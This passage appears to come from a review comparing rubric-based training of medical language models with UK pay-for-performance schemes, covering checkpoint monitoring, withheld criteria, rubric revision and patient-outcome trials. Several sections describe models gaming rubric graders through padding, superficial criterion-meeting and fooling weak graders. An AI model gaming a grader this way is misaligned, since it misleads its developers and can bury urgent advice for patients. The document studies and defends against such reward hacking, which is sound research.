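Evaluators can avoid this choice by reporting the break-even rate, which is the gain in score divided by the extra length. In this example it is one point per thousand characters. For the models that Ryu and colleagues trained, the gain in recall is 1.9 points per thousand extra characters with the weighted sum and 9.0 with FORK. Readers can then decide whether the added content is worth reading.

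Shortening answers during training is less useful. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the length limit in one experiment, appropriateness barely changed. All the paper's rubric-trained models also lost reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The weighted-sum model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, so they would usually have escaped this penalty.

Content matters even when models have the same length limit. When the researchers restricted both models to 2,048 tokens, graders preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the weighted-sum model's in 83% of the pairs with a clear winner. A short answer can leave out urgent advice, and some questions need a long answer. A length adjustment is therefore more useful as a warning sign in evaluation than as the main correction to a reward.

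### Keeping some criteria unrewarded

Doran and colleagues concluded that anyone who judges an incentive scheme should also monitor the activities it doesn't pay for. Developers can do this more rigorously than the researchers could. They still have the base model, so they can compare the trained model with it instead of projecting a trend. They can also choose at random which criteria to reward, so that the rewarded and unrewarded criteria are alike.

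In an invented example, a developer withholds a random fifth of the criteria from the reward. The developer also adds a separate set of criteria for things to avoid and never includes them in the reward.

| Criteria | Met by base model | Met by trained model | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded | 40% | 58% | +18 |
| Withheld at random | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| Things to avoid, never rewarded | 60% | 54% | −6 |

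Scores on the withheld criteria rose by 10 points, so more than half of the 18-point gain carried over to criteria that training did not reward. The other 8 points came from rewarding the particular criteria. A fall in the withheld scores would have been evidence of neglect. The developer should withhold overlapping criteria together, because otherwise rewarding one will raise the score on the other.

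The randomly withheld criteria can't reveal every problem. They have the same author as the rewarded criteria and mostly ask for more content, so padding an answer raises the score on both. The developer therefore also needs the set of criteria listing things to avoid, preferably written by someone who did not write the training rubric. HealthBench's consensus criteria can also serve as an unrewarded check.

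Some unscored qualities need a direct measure instead of another yes-or-no criterion:

| Quality at risk | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Urgent advice that the reader will see | Words before the first urgent instruction |
| Accuracy | False claims per answer, as well as the share of claims that are false |
| Restraint | Needless tests and treatments per hundred answers |
| Continuity | Whether later answers use what the user said earlier |

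Evaluators should measure the base model first and report results for users with emergencies separately. They should also have clinicians compare some pairs of answers without a rubric. If language models make these comparisons too, evaluators should use at least two prompts written in advance, because the wording can change the result.

The last measure in the table requires whole conversations, because a model that answers one message well may still ask again about an allergy the user has already mentioned. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* evaluated single answers, as do most of these experiments.

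## Deciding when to stop training and when to change a criterion

Ho and colleagues found that the QOF's payments added least to indicators that were already high (the correlation between level and gain was −0.77). But they found no significant correlation between an indicator's level and how far it had fallen one year after payment ended (0.16). A high score is therefore no evidence that a scheme can safely drop the indicator.

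### What happened when payment stopped

Ho and colleagues compared 31 withdrawn indicators with their earlier trends. The table shows the median gap in percentage points.

| Type of indicator | Number | After one year | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex process | 7 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Simple process | 7 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Intermediate outcome | 11 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatment or immunisation | 6 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
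| All | 31 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

These falls are larger than the gains from introducing payment, except for treatments and immunisations, but the two sets contain different indicators. Where the reviewers could match similar indicators, the first-year effects were almost equal, with a gain of 3.8 points after payment began and a fall of 3.9 points after it ended. The falls are easier to interpret than the gains because recorded quality was stable before payment ended.

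Much of this evidence comes from two large studies. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients to track 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 and 6 that kept them. All 12 fell in the first year after the payments ended, while the other 6 hardly changed. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with hypertension fell by 62.3 percentage points, thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid by 12.1, and cholesterol control in heart disease by 10.7.

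Scotland abolished the whole QOF in April 2016 but kept collecting the data for three years. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland's results with those of England, where payment continued. Relative to England, Scotland was significantly worse on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 after three. The table gives the difference for five indicators, in percentage points.

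| Indicator | How the result enters the record | After one year | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −31.0 | −40.2 |
| Foot screening in diabetes | Staff tick a box | −13.8 | −22.8 |
| Controlled blood pressure in hypertension | Staff enter a reading | −10.5 | −13.7 |
| HbA1c of 75 mmol/mol or less in diabetes | The laboratory result arrives automatically | −3.2 | −5.0 |
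| Drugs against clotting in heart disease | The computer logs the prescription | −0.8 | −1.4 |

The falls were largest for indicators that depended most on staff to record the care. Doctors may have kept measuring blood pressure but typed the reading as ordinary text, which the indicator does not count. Morales and colleagues conclude that withdrawal probably had a small negative effect on actual care. The fall in thyroid tests supports a real effect, because when a practice orders a test, the result goes on file without further effort. Care plans and lifestyle advice fell much more, but nobody knows how much of that fall reflected a change in care.

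The Scottish study had only three yearly measurements before the change and three after, and its indicators mostly concerned heart disease, stroke and diabetes. But it had an English control group, so a general change in medicine is unlikely to have caused the falls.

Morales and colleagues cite an earlier study in which performance on eight indicators held steady after payment for them ended. For seven of the eight, practices still had to do the same work to be paid for another indicator. For instance, a practice no longer paid for measuring blood pressure still had to measure it to be paid for controlling it.

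Replacing a whole scheme at once can disrupt even the parts that stay. In Tower Hamlets in London, 29 practices left the QOF for a local scheme with fewer targets. According to *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, their scores fell, mostly by small amounts, on all five of the studied indicators that the new scheme still paid for and on five of the six that it only monitored.

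### An unintended effect after the incentive ended

The QOF began paying for atrial fibrillation care in 2006. It rewarded practices for the share of patients on their register who took anticoagulants. Recording a patient's condition as "resolved" removed them from the register, so doing this for an untreated patient raised the practice's score.

Atrial fibrillation rarely resolves. Quinn, Hosier and colleagues (2022), in *An interrupted time-series analysis of the effects of withdrawal of financial incentives*, cite earlier work showing that 83% of patients whose atrial fibrillation was recorded as resolved were not taking anticoagulants at the time. After 2013, these patients had as many strokes as those with continuing atrial fibrillation. Many of the "resolved" codes were therefore probably wrong.

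Quinn and colleagues followed 251,526 patients. When the incentive began, the number of new "resolved" codes per month rose by 1.55 per 1,000 patients in England and 0.79 in Scotland. When Scotland ended the incentive ten years later, the rate changed by −0.39 (95% confidence interval −3.21 to +2.42).

They found no evidence that withdrawal reversed the effect, but there was little left to reverse. The rate had been falling slowly for years, and its median after withdrawal was 0.26, close to the 0.31 before the incentive existed. Ending payment also doesn't correct wrong codes already in patients' records, and those patients stay off the register until someone corrects them.

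### How quality changes during a training run

In model training, the equivalent changes can happen within a day or two. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers reran their main experiment, saving the model every 50 steps and testing each version on 300 conversations. The table gives the average appropriateness score over three runs.

| Training step | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
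| 0 (base model) | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 50 | 35.9 | 50.3 |
| 300 | 23.8 | 35.3 |

When the reward was a weighted sum, 62% of the decline happened in the first sixth of training. No version saved after the start came close to the base model, so stopping early would not have prevented most of the decline, and only a different reward could have. With ProRubric, which gives credit for groups of criteria, stopping at step 50 would have avoided most of the loss.

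The decline came later in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. With their weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its earlier gain. With the strong grader, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed level.

The training reward reached its highest value at or just before the last checkpoint in every run, including those in which the reference panel's scores had already started to fall. A developer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop.

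### The self-internalization gap

Testing every checkpoint with a panel of strong graders is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the model itself. During training, the model never sees the rubric. Their self-internalization gap measures how much its answers would change if it did. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 test questions.
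2. Have the same model calculate how probable each token (a word or part of a word) in those answers is, once with the rubric in view and once with only the question. Average the logarithms of these probabilities over each answer.
3. Subtract one average from the other:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, because the model is more likely to write such answers when it can see the rubric. Suppose the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it. The gap is then −0.30, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. If the gap later shrinks to −0.15, a typical token is about 14% less probable, so the model has come closer to writing those answers without the rubric.

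This works only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good and stay good. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the model's ordinary answers never got above 0.38. Even the base model scored 0.75 when it could read the criteria. The ordinary answers should therefore move towards these as a model learns to meet the criteria, but not necessarily if it is learning to fool the grader. That probably explains why the gap stopped closing in the runs with the weak grader.

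In the four main runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The peaks were within 100 steps of each other in every run. In the medical runs with the weak grader, they coincided for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and for the 32-billion model the gap peaked 75 steps before the reward.

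Answer length does not explain the result. Answers grew more with the weak grader than with the strong one, yet the gap closed less.

Choosing the checkpoint by the gap had a small practical benefit. It lost at most 0.13% of panel reward compared with the best checkpoint, while choosing by the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Using a better grader made a larger difference. The best checkpoint trained with the weak grader scored 29.3% on HealthBench, while the last checkpoint trained with the strong grader scored 31.6%.

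The gap also doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, although judges who did not see the rubric preferred the base model's answers. A developer who relied on it alone would have kept training.

### Why a stronger KL penalty is not a substitute

With a KL penalty, training tries to raise

reward − β × distance from the base model

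where the distance measures how differently the two models assign probabilities to the same text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula takes no account of whether a change is good. A new emergency warning costs as much as a new paragraph of padding if the base model was equally unlikely to write either.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports results that fit this explanation. With the weighted sum, a penalty of 0.005 reduced coverage from 32.1 to 28.8 but left appropriateness at 25.8, and the answers were slightly longer than without a penalty. Appropriateness recovered only with a penalty of 0.04, when coverage and length were also close to the base model's. ProRubric with the same penalty scored 53.6 for appropriateness and 28.4 for coverage, compared with 54.1 and 26.6 for the base model.

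At that strength, the model has learned so little that the choice of reward hardly matters. ProRubric's lead over the weighted sum in appropriateness shrank from 10.8 points without a penalty to 4.3 with it. A moderate penalty still helps when used with a better reward, as the earlier result for ProRubric at 0.01 showed, but it can't make up for a bad reward.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

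Another option is to keep training and change the criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a paper on rubrics that adapt to the model, explains that a rubric can be too strict early in training, so every answer scores low and the model learns little. Later, the model may meet most of the criteria or find shortcuts that the rubric's author did not foresee.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe Online Rubrics, an early method from Rezaei and colleagues (2025). A language model compares answers from the model in training with those from a reference model and writes new criteria based on the differences. DR Tulu, a system covered in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), adds rules against new forms of reward hacking as they appear.

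Li and colleagues object that a difference between two answers may have nothing to do with quality, and that a grader can easily miss a new trick without a good answer for comparison. Some methods also only add criteria, so the list grows, criteria start to conflict and grading becomes less accurate.

In their own method, CARE, GPT-4.1 first sees the rubric and writes a reference answer to each question. At every training step, a language model compares this reference with the highest-scoring new answer, because a successful trick is most likely to show up there. If the new answer met a criterion only superficially, the language model rewrites the criterion or adds a ban, and any answer that breaks the ban gets no reward. If it finds no sign of a trick, it uses the most important difference in quality between the two answers to add or sharpen a criterion.

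Suppose a criterion is "advises when to seek urgent care" and the top answer to a question about a headache says "see a doctor if you are worried". The reference says to call an ambulance if the headache came on suddenly and is the worst the person has ever had. The revised criterion could require the answer to name a warning sign specific to headaches and say whom to call.

In a test on general instructions, CARE was the only method whose win rate against GPT-4.1's answers kept improving over 300 training steps. The experiment did not cover medicine, where a confident reference answer may be wrong. The same model graded the answers and looked for tricks, so it could have missed the same fault in both roles.

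### Chasing the last exploit

*RubricArmor* (2026) raises the more basic objection that revising a rubric during training can address only behaviour the model has already shown. Its method simulates reward hacking and repairs the rubric before training starts. This resembles the edit tests described earlier. It avoids waiting for hacks to appear during training, but it can prevent only those that the simulation finds.

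The delay matters because training is fast. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 50 training steps used 25,600 graded answers and reduced appropriateness by 20 points. A developer who reviewed that rubric every 50 steps would have found the decline only after most of it had happened.

A late correction may also have little effect. Under GRPO, a new ban changes the model only if some of the sampled answers to a question comply with it and others don't. If 20% of answers still avoid the trick, a group of eight has an 83% chance of containing at least one such answer. If only 1% avoid it, the chance falls to 8%, and most questions provide no training signal for the ban. At that stage, it is better to return to an earlier checkpoint than to continue training with a corrected rubric.

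Frequent changes also cause problems. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that keeps a record of past evaluations to use when revising the rubric. Its instructions say to revise the rubric when rewards are high but answers have become generic, and warn that drastic changes can destabilise a model that is learning well. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) proposes switching between training the model and improving the rubric, depending on how informative the rewards still are. Fan and Yoon revise criteria in response to the model's errors but keep the original rubric's requirements, which limits how far the rubric can drift.

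Revising the criteria also makes the training reward harder to interpret. If the criteria become stricter, the reward can fall while the answers improve. Developers therefore need a test that stays the same across revisions.

### Why a model does not revert

Doctors can go back to old habits when payment ends, and the Scottish records suggest that many did within a year, at least in what they wrote down. A model's parameters do not change when its reward ends, so whatever it learned, useful or harmful, stays until someone trains it again or restores an earlier version.

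A mistake in a rubric is therefore more persistent than a mistake in a payment scheme, but easier to undo completely. A developer who has saved the checkpoints can go back to the model from before the mistake, while a health service can't restore its doctors' habits or its patients' records.

If training continues after a criterion is removed, the behaviour it rewarded may still fade, because the remaining criteria can lead the model to behave differently. Morales and colleagues advise health services to keep collecting data after withdrawing an indicator. The same advice applies to training and is easy to follow, because a grader can keep marking a criterion that no longer counts towards the reward.

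### Rules for stopping, revising and retiring

The rules below follow from this evidence, but nobody has tested them together. They apply to stopping a run:

1. Before training, decide how far the score on the unrewarded criteria may fall below the base model's. Set a separate limit for urgent care.
2. Test every 10 steps up to step 50, then every 25. A first test at step 50 can come too late.
3. Stop when the unrewarded score falls in two tests in a row, and return to the best checkpoint. With 300 yes-or-no results near 55%, the 95% margin of error is almost 6 points either way, so a single small drop may be chance. Treat a self-internalization gap that has stopped closing as a reason to run the full test early.
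4. If even the first checkpoint is below the limit, change the reward instead of stopping sooner.
5. Report the final result on questions that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. The best of 20 checkpoints will look better than it is, partly through luck.

For single criteria, the right decision depends on why the criterion has stopped working.

| Finding | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Answers earn credit without meeting the criterion | Rewrite it and restart from a checkpoint where the trick was still rare |
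| No sampled answer meets it | Check that it is correct, then split it into easier steps |
| Nearly every answer meets it, and clinicians agree | Keep it if it concerns urgent care or dangerous drugs |
| Another rewarded criterion already requires the same thing | Retire it, but keep measuring it |
| New evidence contradicts it | Replace it and train again |

The third row differs from usual practice in payment schemes. A health service has a good reason to retire an indicator that nearly every patient meets, because otherwise it keeps paying for care that is no longer improving. Ho and colleagues report that the British government came to see the QOF this way. Keeping a criterion in a weighted sum takes only the grader's time, and it protects against a later decline. The criterion has no effect on the advantages while all the answers to a question meet it, but it counts again, without any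 action by the developer, if some answers start to miss it.

For the last row, the developer has to replace the old criterion with one that rewards the current advice. If a guideline stops recommending a drug and the developer only removes the criterion that rewarded recommending it, the model will probably go on recommending the drug. Before releasing the model, the developer should check that it no longer gives the old advice.

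## Testing a rubric-trained model against patient outcomes

The experiments on rubric training measured what a model wrote, and none followed the people who might read it. A developer who wants to know whether the advice helps patients can choose from five kinds of test. Each test in the table comes closer to measuring patient outcomes than the one above it, and is usually slower and more expensive.

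| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria kept out of training | Whether training damaged qualities that the reward ignored | Whether clinicians would agree |
| Blind clinician review | Whether doctors consider the advice sound | What people do with the advice |
| People using the model on set cases | Whether people can get good advice out of it | How they behave when they are ill |
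| Use in clinics, with errors counted | Whether clinicians make fewer mistakes | Whether fewer mistakes lead to better health |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | Whether the next model would have the same effect |

### Unrewarded criteria and blind clinician review

Most of the evidence on rubric training itself comes from criteria that were not rewarded in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained model differed from its base model only in the training, so the training must have caused the 28-point fall in appropriateness. But language models gave all the verdicts, and such graders can disagree widely. When two of them compared answers to science questions without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the base model's answer in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna picked it in 90%. In medicine, a grader from the same family as the training grader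 was also too lenient. On nearly half of the consensus criteria, it passed answers from the trained model that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, compared with about a quarter for answers from the base model.

Having clinicians judge answers without knowing their source is a better check. The closest example for rubric-trained models is the blinded comparison by Lv and colleagues, but it did not assess medical content.

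The most thorough blind review is of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients about their symptoms. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and was first on the list for 56%.

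Other doctors then rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and from the patients' own doctors, all put in a common format that hid the source. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the plans from the patients' doctors higher for practicality and cost.

With only 98 patients, the raters could have missed a real difference. The comparison also wasn't fully independent, because the patients' doctors had received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment. The researchers did not show AMIE's treatment plans to patients or their doctors, so the plans could not have helped or harmed anyone.

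In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) ran a larger review. They invited Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and 13,917 did. In 517 cases where the user had reported a doctor's diagnosis, blinded clinicians compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with lists that other clinicians had written from the same conversation. The chatbot's lists were more often right, with an odds ratio of 2.56. However, the clinicians who wrote the other lists had only a transcript and couldn't ask their own questions as they would in practice.

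### People using a model

A model that does well on a doctor's description of a case may do badly when the user leaves out the key symptom. Breda and colleagues cite a study by Bean and colleagues (2025) in which members of the public used chatbots on set cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 95% when the chatbots read the case directly and about 35% when ordinary people described it to them.

Doctors may not gain much from a model either. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through standard cases with or without a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it.

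A chatbot can recover some of what users leave out by asking the right questions. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot that ran on the same model with different instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user first. The interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average. Most rubric training grades a single reply, so a model can earn credit for asking a question but not for using the answer well.

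Patients may not feel helped by a chatbot session that clinicians rate highly. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared two versions of a Google chatbot that 802 people used to prepare for a medical appointment. One version had minimal instructions and the other followed a structured procedure. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of the structured sessions they reviewed and 51% of the others. Among patients who answered a survey, 74% felt prepared after a structured session and 57% after a session with minimal instructions. However, in sessions rated by both clinicians and patients, the two sets of scores were not significantly correlated.

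### Counting errors in clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads the notes as a clinician enters them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open a red alert but can overrule it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 of the visits, without knowing which visits had involved the tool.

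| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits needed to prevent one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The panel saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and the largest reduction was in history errors, which include missing details. A language model, GPT-4.1, found a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians did (22% compared with 13%).

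Management also contributed to the result. In the first month, clinicians often ignored red alerts. Penda then began telling each clinician how often their visits ended with an unresolved alert and how they compared with colleagues, and it coached those who did poorly. The tool's effect grew after that. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might see less improvement.

Penda also called patients eight days after their visit, and about 39% responded. Among those who responded, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

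### Trials that followed patients

A second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used a patient outcome as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. Family physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool decided which events counted as treatment failures.

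Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients treated with the tool and 9% of those treated without it.

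The notes improved much more clearly. Among 2,000 visits the physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. But antibiotic use for fever, treatment of high blood pressure and patient satisfaction showed no clear change.

One reason may be that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians had followed only 20% fully and 57% in part. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure. They estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

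Other trials have measured outcomes that matter less to health. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Patients who first used a chatbot had 29% shorter consultations and found it easier to communicate with the doctor. The main outcomes did not include health, so the trial can't show whether the shorter consultations were as good for patients.

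A trial of an AI system that was not a language model shows that deaths can serve as the main outcome. According to the systematic review, researchers randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients to two groups. Doctors of patients in one group received a warning when the system predicted a high risk of death from the patient's electrocardiogram. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without warnings.

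Studies with weaker designs can also find fewer hospital admissions. Yesil (2026), in *AI primary care cuts hospitalizations in China study*, summarises a comparison of 420 older patients. Patients at clinics with AI tools had 37% lower odds of admission, but those clinics may have differed in other ways, so the tools are only one possible explanation. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* describes a planned randomised trial of a chatbot's effect on complications after heart bypass surgery.

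### Why these studies cannot isolate rubric training

No trial has compared a rubric-trained medical model with an otherwise similar model on patient outcomes. The table shows what the main studies compared instead.

| Study | Model | What differed between the groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | AI or doctor |
| Breda and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Instructions to the model |
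| Tan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Instructions to the model |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | Tool or no tool |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Tool or no tool |
| Tao and colleagues | A small GPT-4 model | Chatbot or no chatbot |

All six teams adapted general models with written instructions, not with medical rubric rewards. OpenAI or Google may have used rubrics in the models' general training, but these comparisons could not separate the effect of rubrics from that of everything else in the models. The set-case studies have the same limitation because they also used general chatbots.

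Tao and colleagues came closest to testing a training method. Before their trial, they compared their chatbot with a version of the same model fine-tuned on local medical conversations. The fine-tuned version did worse, but they made this comparison in a simulation and did not test that version in the trial.

### When a rubric score can stand in for an outcome

Trials that measure patient outcomes are expensive, so a developer would like to use a rubric score as a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is a measure used in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it is available sooner.

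Doctors have learned to be careful with surrogate measures. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, tested this practice. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

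The extra beats predicted which patients would die, but not what the treatment would do. A rubric score could fail in the same way. If patients who receive high-scoring answers recover more often, the reason may only be that a cold is easier to write about, and easier to recover from, than a vague pain in the chest. If so, training a model to score higher would not help more patients recover.

To validate a surrogate, researchers therefore compare treatment effects across many trials. For rubric scores, each trial would compare two models and supply one pair of numbers, the gain in score and the gain in patients' health. The researchers would then fit a line:

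bad outcomes avoided = *a* + *b* × gain in rubric score

The score is a good surrogate if the points lie close to the line, *b* is clearly above zero and *a* is near zero. The usual measure of closeness is R², the share of the variation in outcome gains that the score gains explain. The table gives invented results for five trials under two possibilities.

| Gain in rubric score (points) | Admissions avoided per 1,000 patients, if the score is a good surrogate | Admissions avoided per 1,000 patients, if it is a poor one |
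| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| **R²** | **0.99** | **0.13** |

With the good surrogate, each extra point means about 0.2 fewer admissions per 1,000 patients, so a developer could predict the benefit of a new model from its score. With the poor surrogate, four of the five models still help patients, but the score doesn't show which helps most.

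Nobody has the data to draw this line for any medical rubric. OpenAI reports that o3 scores twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench. If HealthBench is a good surrogate, repeating the Penda trial with o3 should show a larger benefit than the original trial did with GPT-4o. But that would be only one comparison, and the two models differ in many other ways.

In a randomised trial in California, a checklist score rose with no visible benefit to patients. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which a language model graded emergency doctors on SEP-1, the American checklist for treating sepsis. Half of the 66 doctors received feedback soon after every case. Their compliance was 82.9%, compared with 70.1% for the rest, but deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care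 did not differ significantly between the groups.

The trial had 301 patients, too few to rule out a benefit. But most of the gain on the checklist came from one item, which requires a large dose of fluid or a written reason for giving less, so some doctors may have improved their notes without changing their treatment.

A surrogate that works for one kind of treatment may fail for another, so rubric scores that predict patient outcomes for other models may not predict them for rubric-trained ones. A larger model may score higher because it knows more medicine, but rubric training may raise scores by teaching a model to mention more things. The line relating scores to outcomes would therefore have to come from trials of rubric-trained models, perhaps separately for each way of computing the reward. Scores on unrewarded criteria are better candidates for a surrogate because training has not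 directly optimized them.

### A trial of rubric training

The missing trial would compare a rubric-trained model with its base model. For example, patients might describe a new symptom in their clinic's app, the model would reply, and staff would read the exchange before seeing the patient. Half the clinics would use the base model and half the trained one, with the same instructions and interface. Tan and colleagues used this kind of design to compare instructions.

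Patients and staff don't need to know which model they have, although long answers may reveal it. The researchers shouldn't shorten the answers to prevent this, because length is part of what rubric training changes. Before the trial, the trained model should have done well on unrewarded criteria and in blind clinician review. A third group of clinics without any model would show whether either version is better than ordinary care.

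Suppose the main outcome is an unplanned hospital admission within 30 days, and that 2.0% of patients have one with the base model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6% at the 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984) ÷ (0.020 − 0.016)² ≈ 17,300 patients

This is enough if the researchers assign patients individually. But staff who read the model's answers may change how they treat everyone, so it is safer to assign whole clinics. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, which means that each one adds less information. The number of patients has to increase by a factor of

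1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × intracluster correlation

The intracluster correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. With 200 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 2.99, so each group needs about 51,800 patients.

| Patients per clinic | Factor | Patients per group | Clinics per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.49 | 25,800 | 517 |
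| 100 | 1.99 | 34,500 | 346 |
| 200 | 2.99 | 51,800 | 260 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 86,500 | 217 |

Adding patients at the same clinics helps less and less. At this correlation, the trial needs at least 174 clinics in each group, however many patients each clinic enrols. The correlation has a large effect on the total, so a pilot study should estimate it. If the correlation were 0.001, each group would need about 20,800 patients at 104 clinics.

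The assumed fall from 2.0% to 1.6% is also optimistic. It is a 20% reduction, close to the 23% lower odds that Agweyu and colleagues estimated for having a model compared with having none. Two versions of the same model will probably differ by less. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the trial would need 73,100 patients per group, even if it assigned them individually.

Patients who never use the model weaken the effect in the same way. Of the 5,960 people Tan and colleagues randomly assigned to a chatbot, only 802 had a conversation that entered the analysis. It is better to assign people when they send their first question than when they agree to take part. When only patients see the assistant, this timing also makes it practical to assign them individually.

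### Endpoints that need fewer patients

Trials can be far smaller when the outcome is more common. If 20% of patients still have troublesome symptoms after a week, detecting a fall to 16% takes about 1,400 patients per group before adjusting for clinics. That is a twelfth of the number needed to detect the same 20% relative reduction in the admissions example.

Suitable early outcomes include patient-reported symptoms, return visits for the same problem, and the time between an urgent symptom and treatment. Consultation length and the quality of notes are poor substitutes, because both can improve without any benefit to the patient. The model being tested also shouldn't write the records that determine the result. In the Penda trial, researchers collected the main outcome by telephone, so better notes alone could not improve the result.

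Hospital admissions also need careful interpretation, because fewer are not always better. If a model's advice leads a man having a heart attack to stay at home, the trial records one fewer admission, but he may die as a result. The trial should therefore count deaths in and out of hospital, and blinded doctors should judge whether patients who stayed at home needed admission.

A trial can also need fewer patients if it enrols those at higher risk. If 6% of patients would normally need admission, the trial could detect a fall to 4.8% with about 5,600 patients per group. In the electrocardiogram trial, the benefit was mainly among patients whom the AI had classified as high risk. But the results of a trial like this may not apply to healthier people.

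### Subgroups and harms

An average benefit can hide harm to some patients. A rubric-trained model might help people with long-term conditions but make the urgent instruction easy to miss for someone having a stroke. The researchers should name in advance a few subgroups to analyse, such as people with emergencies, patients with several illnesses and people who find medical text hard to read.

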